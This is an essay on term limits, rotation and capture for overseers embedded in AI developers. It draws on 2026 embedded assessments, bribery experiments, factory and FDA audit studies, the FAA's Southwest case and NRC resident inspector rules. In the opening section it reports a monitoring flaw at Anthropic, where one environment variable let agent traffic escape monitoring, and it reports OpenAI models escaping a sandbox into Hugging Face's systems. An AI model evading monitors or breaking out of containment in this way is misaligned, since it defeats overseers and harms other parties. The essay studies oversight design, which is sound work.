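# How Long Overseers Should Stay Inside AI Developers: Rotation, Tenure and Capture

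## What a rule on overseers' tenure has to decide

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators test safeguards from within, read internal records, question staff and report what they find. Most outside evaluators of AI had previously only tested models remotely, though on-site inspection is much older in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Whoever sends people inside a company has to decide how long they stay. Someone who stays for years learns the company thoroughly but may come to see things its way. If people leave after a few weeks, their hard-won knowledge goes with them.

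An *overseer* here is a person from a government body or an independent organisation who works inside an AI developer to check its conduct. The *host* is that developer.

### Who has been inside, and for how long

In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and credits it with finding several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One involved a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on. Changing it made the monitoring system misclassify internal agents' traffic, so that much of that traffic could escape monitoring. METR called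 the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Such knowledge is *site knowledge*, meaning what an overseer knows about one host's systems, people and habits that does not carry over to another host. The METR staff member evidently acquired some of it in three weeks.

The next visit followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which the company was testing them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to find out how the models had behaved. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to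 AI agents that were often unreliable. More days would have let the investigators do more of the analysis themselves, but would not have given them the access they lacked.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and the terms vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
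- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, and that Transluce takes no payment.
- METR plans two assessments. One concerns misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The other concerns monitoring, and the parties have agreed on it only in a preliminary way.
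- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will embed researchers whose main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the Goodfire agreement looks much like contract work. If so, Goodfire's people are overseers only while they are checking OpenAI rather than helping it.

Weeks on site are a rough measure of what an overseer can learn. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must bring the company in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that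 it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Four months under such terms probably produce less site knowledge and less familiarity than four months with an employee's freedom to move around and ask questions. A rule that counts only calendar time will treat these very different exposures as equal.

### What the pledges ask for

The November agreements grew out of promises that chief executives made in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that they would get desks, access badges, access to training and safety procedures, and a right to publish key findings without editorial control from Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues describe the arrangement as ongoing. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged "employee-like access" the same day, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of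 Microsoft signalled general support. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the company wants time to fix findings before publication.

Amodei's pledge comes closest to addressing tenure, but it leaves open how long each evaluator stays. An ongoing arrangement could keep the same evaluator for a decade or bring in a new one every quarter.

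Evaluators set out their own terms on 18 September, in an open letter with more than a hundred signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
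- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak promptly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and on narrow grounds.
- Companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will survive such findings.
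- Access matches that of the host's own highly privileged employees, and includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

None of the five conditions limits tenure. The signatories say that their list is not comprehensive, and a limit on long stays is unlikely to have seemed urgent in September, when only two short visits had been completed anywhere. One condition helps indirectly, because when several organisations work at the same host, one can leave while people who know the site remain.

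The White House Accord came on 29 September, and its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, under which the United States continues to rely on self-regulation. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies will hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). OpenAI presents its four November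 agreements as a way of keeping the accord. The headline terms cover whether a company has an auditor, but not how long it may keep the same one.

### Where governments stand

All the visits and agreements described so far are between a company and a private organisation, and depend on the company's consent. None places a public official inside a developer. The closest laws rely on documents and hired experts. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), California's SB 53 lets government bodies verify companies' claims about their risks. The law also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.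 Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.

Resident inspection would go further. Charnock and colleagues point to the federal statutes and regulations behind on-site inspection of American nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. A government that wanted its own people inside an AI developer would need either a comparable power or an invitation. The choice affects tenure, because an official with a statutory right of entry can stay even if the developer wants them to leave, while an invited evaluator must leave when the contract ends unless the developer signs another. But the Illinois law raises a tenure question even without resident staff, because a company that must hire an auditor every year may keep hiring the same one.

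### The terms

*Tenure* is the time that a person or organisation has spent overseeing the same host. A *term limit* is the longest tenure the rules allow. *Rotation* means replacing an overseer, or the overseeing organisation, on a schedule rather than for cause. A scheduled departure does not suggest that anyone did something wrong, and if the date is public, a host cannot pass off the removal of an overseer it dislikes as routine. A *handover* is the period in which the departing and arriving overseers work side by side, and it is the main chance to pass on unwritten knowledge of the site.

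People use *cooling-off period* for two different restrictions. One bars a former overseer from working for the host for some time after the assignment, so that the prospect of a job there has less influence on their oversight. Certain senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait one year before accepting paid work from an institution they supervised. The other bars a former overseer from overseeing the same host again until some time has passed, which stops them from getting around a term limit by taking a short break. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators may join one of the host's competitors. That protects the host's trade secrets and has little to do with the overseer's independence, so a drafter should keep it in a separate clause.

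*Capture* is a lasting tilt of an overseer's judgement or conduct towards the host's interests, whether or not the overseer is aware of it. A mild report can also have other causes. Suppose a visitor to Anthropic, unlike METR's, had left the environment variable flaw out of the report. The visitor may have lacked the skill to find it. Or the visitor may have found it, tested it, and concluded on good evidence that another safeguard covered it. That would be honest agreement with the host, which a useful overseer must be able to reach. Or somebody at the company may have paid for the visitor's silence, which is bribery, a knowing exchange that can happen on the first day. A captured visitor would find the flaw, hear from a trusted engineer that a fix was coming, drop the matter with a clear conscience, and do much the same the next time.

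A single omission cannot show whether an overseer was captured, lacked skill or honestly agreed with the host, but a pattern can help. An unskilled overseer will miss real faults but also raise false alarms, whereas a captured one errs mostly in the host's favour. The difference is harder to see when an unskilled overseer relies on the host's engineers for explanations, because this also tilts the errors in the host's favour. If the agreement is honest, a competent newcomer with the same evidence should reach roughly the same view. Political pressure on a government's own evaluators is a separate danger, because it need not favour the host.

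Rotation affects each of these cases differently. It removes a captured overseer and breaks up a corrupt relationship, though a briber can approach the successor. If the overseer honestly agreed with the host, rotation requires a handover and changes nothing else. If the overseer lacked skill, rotation may do harm by replacing someone who had begun to understand the site with someone who has not.

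### The decisions

Anyone who drafts a rule on tenure has to settle six things:

- whose clock runs: the person's, the team's or the organisation's
- when the clock starts, and what stops or resets it
- the shortest and the longest stay
- what work a departing overseer may take next
- when a former overseer may return
- who may grant exceptions

A rule on tenure has to decide whether its limit applies to individual overseers or to the organisations they work for, because their time with a developer can differ by years. METR's employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments in partnership with developers from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If remote work counts, METR had been working with Anthropic for three years when its employee arrived. The relationship also looks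 set to continue, since METR designed the company-wide review in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically. A two-year limit on organisations would already have ended this relationship, while the same limit on individuals would not affect it.

An arrangement can therefore be permanent while each person's stay is short. Suppose an institute keeps four overseers at one host with no end date. Each serves for at most two years, and the institute replaces one of them every six months. Once the pattern has settled, the newest member at any time has been there for less than six months and the longest-serving for at least eighteen. After ten years, more than twenty people have passed through, none for longer than two years, but the institute has a tenure of ten. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessment be continuous, which doesn't require any individual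 to stay on. This rotation does not limit the institute's own attachment to the host through its contract, its reputation as the body that knows this company, and the habits that each team teaches the next. A drafter who worries about those has to set a time limit for the organisation or the team as well, perhaps counting from the last time the host faced an entirely new set of people.

**When the clock starts.** The clock could start when the parties sign, when the overseer first arrives, or when the overseer first did any work on the host. For Transluce, signature and arrival are only a few weeks apart. The choice matters more for Apollo, which had already worked with OpenAI on stress-testing the company's training against scheming, meaning covert subversion by a model, before its four months began. Gaps need a rule as well. Transluce expects to finish its six weeks and return in early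 2027. If every new contract resets the clock, an overseer can build up a long tenure through pilots and follow-ups without reaching a limit. If the clock only pauses, somebody has to keep a record of earlier assignments, including those a person did for a different employer.

**The shortest and the longest stay.** Most attention goes to the maximum, but a minimum also matters because it stops a host, or a sending organisation short of staff, from pulling people out just as they become useful. A stay can also end without a set date. Charnock and colleagues distinguish assessments of fixed, flexible and continuous duration, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Such an assignment could end when the evaluators have tested the claims. Of the stays with a stated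 length, Apollo's four months is the longest, so a limit of several years would affect nobody for now. That makes a limit easier to write, since neither side yet has a particular overseer it wants to keep or lose.

A term limit sends overseers onto the job market on a known date, and the host is one of the likelier employers. They may also return to the sending organisation, or move to another host or into government. The field is small and people move around in it quickly. The Carnegie report's list of contributors notes that, since doing the work, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors have a heading for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the evaluators' wider standard on conflicts of interest for overlooking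 pending job offers.

**When a former overseer may return.** A long bar on return makes a term limit more effective, but it also shuts out the people who know the site best. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do this work. With a bar of several years and only a handful of hosts, a drafter could run out of experienced people and have to choose between shortening the bar and accepting novices.

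**Who may grant exceptions.** An extension may be reasonable when an overseer's term ends in the middle of an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because that overseer is the person best placed to investigate it. In the Transluce agreement, OpenAI must approve individual staff members beforehand and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, though Transluce may take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Giving a host a say over individuals has precedent, since states must consent to each inspector whom the International Atomic Energy Agency designates for them. But the same power over tenure would let a host extend the overseers it likes and decline to readmit the others, and the overseers would know this.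 The sending organisation also has an interest, because an extension saves it the cost of training a successor. These interests are a reason to give the decision to someone outside both organisations, and to require a written reason and a new end date for every extension.

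## Working out which risks grow with time on site

Rotation can weaken only those influences that grow the longer an overseer stays. If an overseer already trusts the host on arrival, a successor from the same circle probably will too. If the sending organisation depends on the host for access or money, so does everyone it sends. A drafter therefore needs to know when each route to capture begins and whether it runs through the person or the organisation, though most routes are mixed.

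| Route to capture | On the first day | As tenure grows | In the sending organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ties | Common in a small field | Grow | Managers have ties too |
| Identification with the host's mission | Often strong | May grow; the evidence is mixed | Recruitment can spread it |
| Getting used to the host's way of working | Absent | Grows | Teams pass on habits |
| Dependence on staff goodwill for information | At its strongest | May fall as site knowledge builds up | Strong where access needs the host's consent |
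| Reluctance to reopen earlier judgements | Absent | Grows with each judgement | Published reports commit the organisation |
| Hopes of a job | Present | Probably sharpest near the end of a term | Hopes of a new contract work similarly |

### Bargains and shared outlooks

Economists have often described capture as a bargain. In a 1986 model by Jean Tirole, a principal employs a supervisor to report on an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent, and can hide it but cannot forge it. If the evidence would harm the agent, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it. The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much to report the evidence as the agent would pay to hide it, or by reducing what the agent gains from hiding it. Tirole assumes that the supervisor and agent will keep their bargain, but no court would enforce it, so in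 practice they have to trust each other. Tenure, which otherwise has little to do with the model, matters here because repeated dealings are an obvious way to build that trust.

In 2013 the legal scholar James Kwak described a less deliberate process, which he called "cultural capture". Overseers adopt an industry's outlook because they see its people as similar to themselves, look up to them, or care what they think. *I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) lists the conditions under which Kwak expects this to be worst. They include an industry with high intellectual status and a social purpose that officials can share, many social connections between the two sides, and technically complex questions. Frontier AI meets all of these. Kwak conceded that cultural capture is hard to identify empirically, since an official who has absorbed an industry's view will sincerely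 defend it as correct.

Tirole's supervisor knows that the report is false, whereas Kwak's may believe it. Pay and penalties can deter a supervisor who lies knowingly, but they will do little to deter one who is unaware of doing anything wrong.

### Personal ties and exchanged favours

People who work together for months do each other favours. An engineer might find a missing log for the overseer late on a Friday, and the overseer might later soften a sentence about that engineer's team. Neither would call it a bribe, but people do favours more readily for someone who will still be there next month to return them.

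The best evidence that repetition matters comes from bribery experiments. In *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999), participants, mostly students in Bonn, played 30 rounds as either a firm or a public official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round the firm could send the official up to nine units of an experimental currency, and the official received three times what was sent. The official then chose between two options, one of which gave the firm 20 more units, cost the official six, and took three from each of the 16 other participants. If the official accepted a payment, there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

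Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs with nine groups whose members got a new, randomly chosen partner every round. Rotation reduced the average offer from 2.93 units to 1.65, and the share of rounds in which officials made the harmful choice from 43.3% to 14.3%. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, the version Abbink published in 2004, reaches the same conclusion.

Later experiments had mostly similar results, but they differed in who changed their behaviour. In Fisar, Krčál and colleagues' *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (2020), officials had committed themselves in advance to returning favours. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Chinese and German participants playing officials returned favours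 less often when they faced strangers. German participants playing firms also offered bribes less often.

These results support rotation as a protection against deliberate deals, which are closer to Tirole's bargain than to capture. They also come from an extreme form of rotation, in which Abbink's officials usually faced somebody new each round. An overseer with a two-year limit would deal with the same engineers hundreds of times. The games also involve no learning, so a newcomer plays as well as a veteran. Abbink points out that the experiment leaves out the training that rotation requires and the familiarity it loses, which together are the main argument against rotating overseers at AI developers.

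### Identification with the host's mission

Some overseers feel that they belong to the industry they oversee. Veltrop and de Haan measured this feeling with an anonymous survey at two Dutch financial supervisory authorities, one of them the central bank where both authors worked. Their 254 respondents rated statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Respondents had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial sector before becoming supervisors. Those who had spent longer there identified with it more, a modest effect that is already present when they start supervising. An extra 6.4 years (one standard deviation) went with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in identification.

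Identification with the industry in turn went with slightly worse performance (a standardised coefficient of −0.17). This part of the study is weaker, because respondents scored their own performance as they thought their boss would, and because the raw correlation between identification and performance is close to zero (−0.05). The negative link appears only in a model that also includes how strongly people identify with the supervisory profession. Among those who identified strongly with the profession, identifying with the industry did no measurable harm to performance. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend strengthening that professional identity through courses and professional groups.

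They also argue that their results count against rotation, because attachment to the industry does not change with time spent as a supervisor. Their regression table, however, shows a positive coefficient of 0.14 for years at the supervisory agency, significant at the 5% level and not much smaller than the figure for earlier years in the industry. So attachment may well grow on the job. But the survey counted years at the agency rather than years spent on one bank, so a supervisor who had moved between six banks in six years would look the same as one who had watched a single bank throughout. Neither the text nor the table can settle whether moving people between hosts would help.

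### Getting used to the host's way of working

A practice that alarms an overseer in the first week can look normal by the sixth month, especially if nothing has gone wrong in between. This can happen even if the overseer hasn't become friends with the developer's staff, because people look for problems where they have found them before and stop asking about things that somebody has already explained.

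Two large studies of repeat inspections bear on this route, but neither can fully separate it from friendship. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. All the auditors worked for one large auditing company, which assigned them mainly by language and availability. When a team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations (6.2, against an average of 6.5). The comparison controls for lasting differences between factories and for their general tendency to improve from one audit to the next. It cannot show whether returning auditors missed violations or noticed them and did not report them.

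Four per cent is a small effect, and other features of the audits mattered as much or more. Teams reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit. That conflict of interest exists from the first day, and replacing the auditor would not remove it. More experienced auditors found more violations, though each extra year added less. For a team near the average of almost five years' experience, the study's coefficients imply roughly 3% more violations found with one more year. A company that replaced a returning auditor with someone a year less experienced would therefore lose most of the benefit of the change.

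*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used a better measure of whether inspections worked, because it compared their results with later product recalls. It covered seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. Inspection results predicted recalls well when an investigator was new to the plant. They predicted recalls much less well when the same investigator came back, as Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). Ball suspected that returning investigators became complacent.

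Plants also had more recalls when the same investigator kept returning. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA* puts the increase in the recall rate at 21% after a second visit and 57% after a third. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total.

The figure for third visits calls for caution because the study's online appendix lists only 171 of them, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits. The FDA also did not run an experiment, so a plant that sees the same investigator three times in seven years may differ from other plants, perhaps because it has a history of trouble. The projected reduction of 100 recalls holds only if the repeat visits themselves caused the extra risk.

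Both studies concern people who visit and leave. Overseers inside an AI developer spend far more time with the host, so familiarity could have a larger effect on them, though they also have far more chances to notice what a short visit would miss. In both studies, familiarity made a difference as early as the second visit. If the same is true of resident overseers, a limit of several years would come too late to prevent the early loss, and a shorter limit would repeatedly discard site knowledge. Bringing in a newcomer for part of the work would help with the early loss without removing anyone.

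### Dependence on staff for information

An overseer who knows little about a site has to rely on its staff. They can explain in a minute things that documents may never reveal, such as which dashboard is accurate, who decided to skip a test, and where the real discussion took place. This dependence is greatest on the first day and should fall as the overseer learns to find things alone, so frequent rotation can make it worse by keeping every overseer a beginner.

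Another risk of long tenure is that an overseer who has spent a year earning an engineer's trust may hesitate to publish something that would embarrass the engineer and stop them from talking. A successor would avoid this conflict but would start without the engineer as a source.

The developer's goodwill matters less to an overseer with a legal right to documents and interviews. The AI policy writer Leicht argues that capture is a much bigger problem while developers can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that evaluators could be more adversarial if the government required their presence. If that is correct, the remedy for this route to capture is a stronger right of access, and replacing overseers will do little.

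### Judgements already made

An overseer who has accepted a safeguard and later wants to reject it has to admit either that circumstances have changed or that the first judgement was wrong. This becomes more awkward with each sign-off. It is one of the better arguments for rotation, because a new overseer who never approved the safeguard has no earlier judgement to retract.

The organisation can face the same pressure. If an institute has published a report that calls a monitoring system adequate, a new team from that institute will know that a harsh finding would embarrass its colleagues. There is little direct evidence here. The factory and medical device results fit this explanation, but they fit complacency or friendship equally well.

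### Hopes of a job

An overseer may hope from the first day to be hired by the host, or may have taken the assignment partly for that reason. This hope may matter most near the end of an assignment, and rotation makes assignments end more often. Veltrop and de Haan, citing a review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, say that term limits may make officials more lenient because people who must soon leave care more about their reputation with future employers.

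### Southwest Airlines and its inspectors

Several of these routes operated together in US government oversight of Southwest Airlines. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its hull in flight, and one person died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later ordered airlines to check older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed some of these checks, and the next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline. The rules required the inspector to make sure the planes stayed on the ground.

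The inspector instead encouraged Southwest to report the lapse through a voluntary disclosure programme, which spares airlines a penalty. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), Southwest then flew 46 unchecked aircraft on 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When it inspected the planes, it found cracks in five of them.

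The Inspector General blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the airline and the FAA office that oversaw it. At the House hearing in April 2008, according to Government Executive's *Officials blast FAA relationship with airlines* (2008), FAA inspectors also testified that cosy relationships had led the agency to overlook lapses. The details show what the relationship consisted of:

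- **Personal ties and jobs.** Southwest's compliance manager was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the same principal maintenance inspector. He had moved to the airline within two weeks, and there he ran its disclosure programme and handled its dealings with the FAA.
- **Getting used to lapses.** The office had not reviewed Southwest's system for following safety directives since 1999, and 21 key inspections were at least five years overdue.
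- **Earlier judgements.** The FAA had already accepted disclosures of similar violations, along with Southwest's assurances that it had fixed the causes. Grounding the planes would have cast doubt on those decisions.
- **The organisation.** Since 2003 an FAA customer service initiative had in effect treated airlines as the agency's customers. The disclosure programme also let one inspector accept and close a case without a manager's review.

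*Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008) includes a timeline in which the inspector admits to internal reviewers that the planes should have stayed on the ground. The inspector said the aim had been to avoid a bad effect on the FAA. That explanation doesn't fit neatly with any of the personal motives, and an official newly arrived from another airline's office might have had the same aim.

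Long exposure did not affect every inspector alike. Two other FAA inspectors revealed the case, and one of them had been raising concerns about Southwest's compliance since 2003. In March 2007 one of the two saw a mechanic at a Chicago airport repairing a crack on a plane that the inspector believed was among those Southwest had reported. Someone new to the airline might not have connected the plane to Southwest's report. A rule that reassigned every inspector after three years could have removed the person who kept warning the agency.

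The Inspector General, Calvin Scovel, proposed rotating only the supervisory inspectors, so the other inspectors would have stayed and kept their knowledge of the site in place. He also recommended that a second official review each disclosure, and that former inspectors not act as liaisons between their new employer and the FAA for a period such as two years. The FAA agreed fully to six of the eight recommendations and partly to a seventh, which called for an independent body to investigate employees' safety concerns. It rejected rotation, and Scovel urged it to reconsider.

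The case doesn't show that rotation would have grounded the planes. A new supervisor would not have had the old friendship or the earlier acceptances, but would have inherited the customer policy, the overdue inspections and the power to close a disclosure alone. The second review that the FAA did accept would have put the decision before someone else, however long the supervisor had served.

### The same routes inside an AI developer

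Ties between AI evaluators and developers' staff often form years before any evaluator starts work on site. They go to the same events, share friends and sometimes change employers. Leicht thinks this familiarity makes private evaluators more useful than government officials, and predicts that a developer's internal chat channel would go quiet if officials from the National Security Agency joined it. But the familiarity also creates what Leicht calls a "social capture risk". Leicht suggests rotation and a larger number of evaluating organisations as partial remedies. Leicht still expects blind spots to remain, and concludes that the government will have to oversee the evaluators as well.

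Rotation can interrupt friendships that form during an assignment, but it does much less about a social or professional circle that both the departing and arriving overseers belong to. A drafter worried about such a circle would do better to recruit some overseers from outside it, for instance from aviation safety or bank supervision, and accept that they will need longer to learn the site.

Shared beliefs about AI are also present on the first day. Many evaluators chose their work because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and many members of developers' safety teams joined for the same reason. This may make an overseer stricter than an ordinary auditor. But an overseer may also come to think that this developer is more careful than its rivals and that a damaging report would mainly help the less careful ones, and so be more lenient. Without an equivalent of the Dutch survey for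 AI evaluators, any view of which effect is larger is a guess. The Dutch results suggest that a strong identity as an evaluator offers some protection, and evaluators have begun to build one through common standards such as their open letter in September.

A newcomer's clearest advantage is being less habituated. METR's staff member probably found much of what they did at Anthropic through skill at attacking such systems, but it may also have helped that they had not spent a year learning which parts everyone considers safe. AI developers also change their systems quickly, so an overseer who is used to last year's monitoring may rely on knowledge that no longer applies. Long tenure may therefore add less site knowledge than it would at a nuclear plant.

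It is harder to get staff to speak candidly, and events at OpenAI this autumn probably made it harder still. On 1 October 2026, Sinkewicz relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team, who had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI says the three violated its protocols for handling such information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

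If OpenAI's account is right, the company enforced a rule that any business with secrets needs, and that protects users and national security as well as profits. In the researchers' defence, one could argue that staff should be able to tell an outside safety organisation about a danger. The strength of that defence depends on what they shared and whether they had first tried an approved channel. The dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI captured anybody, but they may lead colleagues who are unsure what they can share to say nothing to outsiders, including assessors the company has invited in.

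An overseer can partly overcome that caution by staying long enough for staff to see how they handle what they are told in confidence. After each rotation, the new overseer has to start over, unless the departing one introduces them to the people who have been willing to talk. A host can help staff trust an overseer sooner by stating in writing what they may disclose and promising not to punish them for it. That promise also covers disclosures to the next overseer, whom staff have not yet met.

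## Capping an individual's stay: the record of resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants since 1978, and for most of that time it has limited how long each inspector may stay. The limit was three years at first and is now ten. This is the closest precedent for a limit on individual overseers at AI developers, though there is much better evidence on the drawbacks of moving inspectors than on whether moving them prevents capture.

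### What a resident inspector does

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. In the summer of 1978 the NRC moved the first 20 inspectors to plants full time. In 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, studied the switch to resident inspectors. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* reports that the travelling inspectors had spent about a quarter of their time at plants and the rest preparing, travelling and writing up their inspections. On site, they often read records instead of watching work.

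A resident walks through the plant, watches tests and repairs, checks the company's reports against what is happening, and is usually the first NRC official to assess an accident or equipment failure. Much of the job is choosing what to inspect, because the programme covers only small samples of a plant's activities. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the part of the agency's manual that governs residents, calls for at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site during nights, weekends and holidays, at times the company cannot predict. A site should not go more than three working days in a row without a qualified inspector.

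Sites with one or two reactors normally have two residents, and sites with three reactors have three. Specialists from the regional offices also visit. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a staff comparison with other agencies written for the commissioners, counts 119 residents at 57 locations.

Unlike the factory auditors and medical device investigators, resident inspectors see the same people every working day for years. By 1980, members of Congress had asked the NRC whether one person could know enough to oversee a whole plant, and whether constant contact with its staff would make residents lose their objectivity.

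### From three years to ten

| From | Longest stay at one site | Reasons the NRC gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Objectivity had not been a problem, and a second resident at many sites would help protect it |
| January 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would cost the agency experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced people for the agency's offices |
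| Fiscal 1998, phased in | 7 years | A projected saving of $1.75 million |
| September 2025 (approved) | 10 years | Continued difficulty in filling the posts |

No resident had to move under the first two limits. The earliest residents would have reached the three-year limit in the summer of 1981, but the NRC raised it to five years that year. In 1982, before anyone could reach five years, the agency's executive director let regional managers grant extensions case by case. By the time of the GAO's study, the NRC had still not made any resident relocate, because it feared that many would resign.

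The table gives the reasons for the 1981 change that the GAO reported two years later. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), an NRC staff paper, has an attached history of the programme that describes the change against a background of high inflation, rising mortgage rates and heavy turnover among the first residents. The agency introduced a special pay scale in the same year to recruit and keep inspectors. Both accounts may be true, since an agency short of inspectors would have had an incentive to conclude that longer stays were safe.

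The NRC has made the rule stricter only once, in 1988. Callan attributes the decision to four more years of experience and mentions no incident that prompted it. Managers also wanted residents to bring what they had learned back to the regional offices and headquarters, so even this change was partly about staffing.

The seven-year limit began as a cost-saving measure. In August 1997 the commissioners approved a plan to suspend the five-year rule for two years. According to a footnote, the suspension could serve as a pilot to find out whether longer stays were appropriate. To save on moving costs sooner, the staff planned to apply a seven-year limit case by case starting in fiscal 1998, which began in October 1997. The limit then stayed at seven years until 2025.

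NRC staff recommended a longer limit in SECY-25-0042, which the agency's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2025* (2025) dates to 21 May of that year. Commissioner Christopher Hanson voted for it in June. Resident inspectors live in the communities around their plants, and Hanson (2025) argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that making them move at least every seven years made the posts harder to fill. On 16 September, the commissioners chose the staff's third option, a ten-year limit (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

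The commissioners also told the staff to recruit from the physical sciences as well as engineering, and to let residents telework full time for up to three years after a tour ends. The telework measure makes leaving a site less disruptive without lengthening anyone's stay there. They asked for a later assessment of how these changes affect recruitment and retention, but not of how the longer limit affects objectivity.

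The manual chapter that took effect on 1 July 2026 limits every resident inspector's assignment to ten years, and the NRC (2026) listed that chapter as the current version in mid-July. Many sources still give the limit as seven years. The chapter still cites a 1998 memorandum on "the Seven-Year Relocation Policy", which makes the old figure easy to pick up by mistake.

The same chapter settles most of the questions that a drafter of such a rule would face:

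- The clock runs for one person at one site, and promotion from resident to senior resident does not reset it. A move to a neighbouring plant with a different operator counts as a new assignment.
- Managers should not move a resident to another location in the first four years without approval from headquarters.
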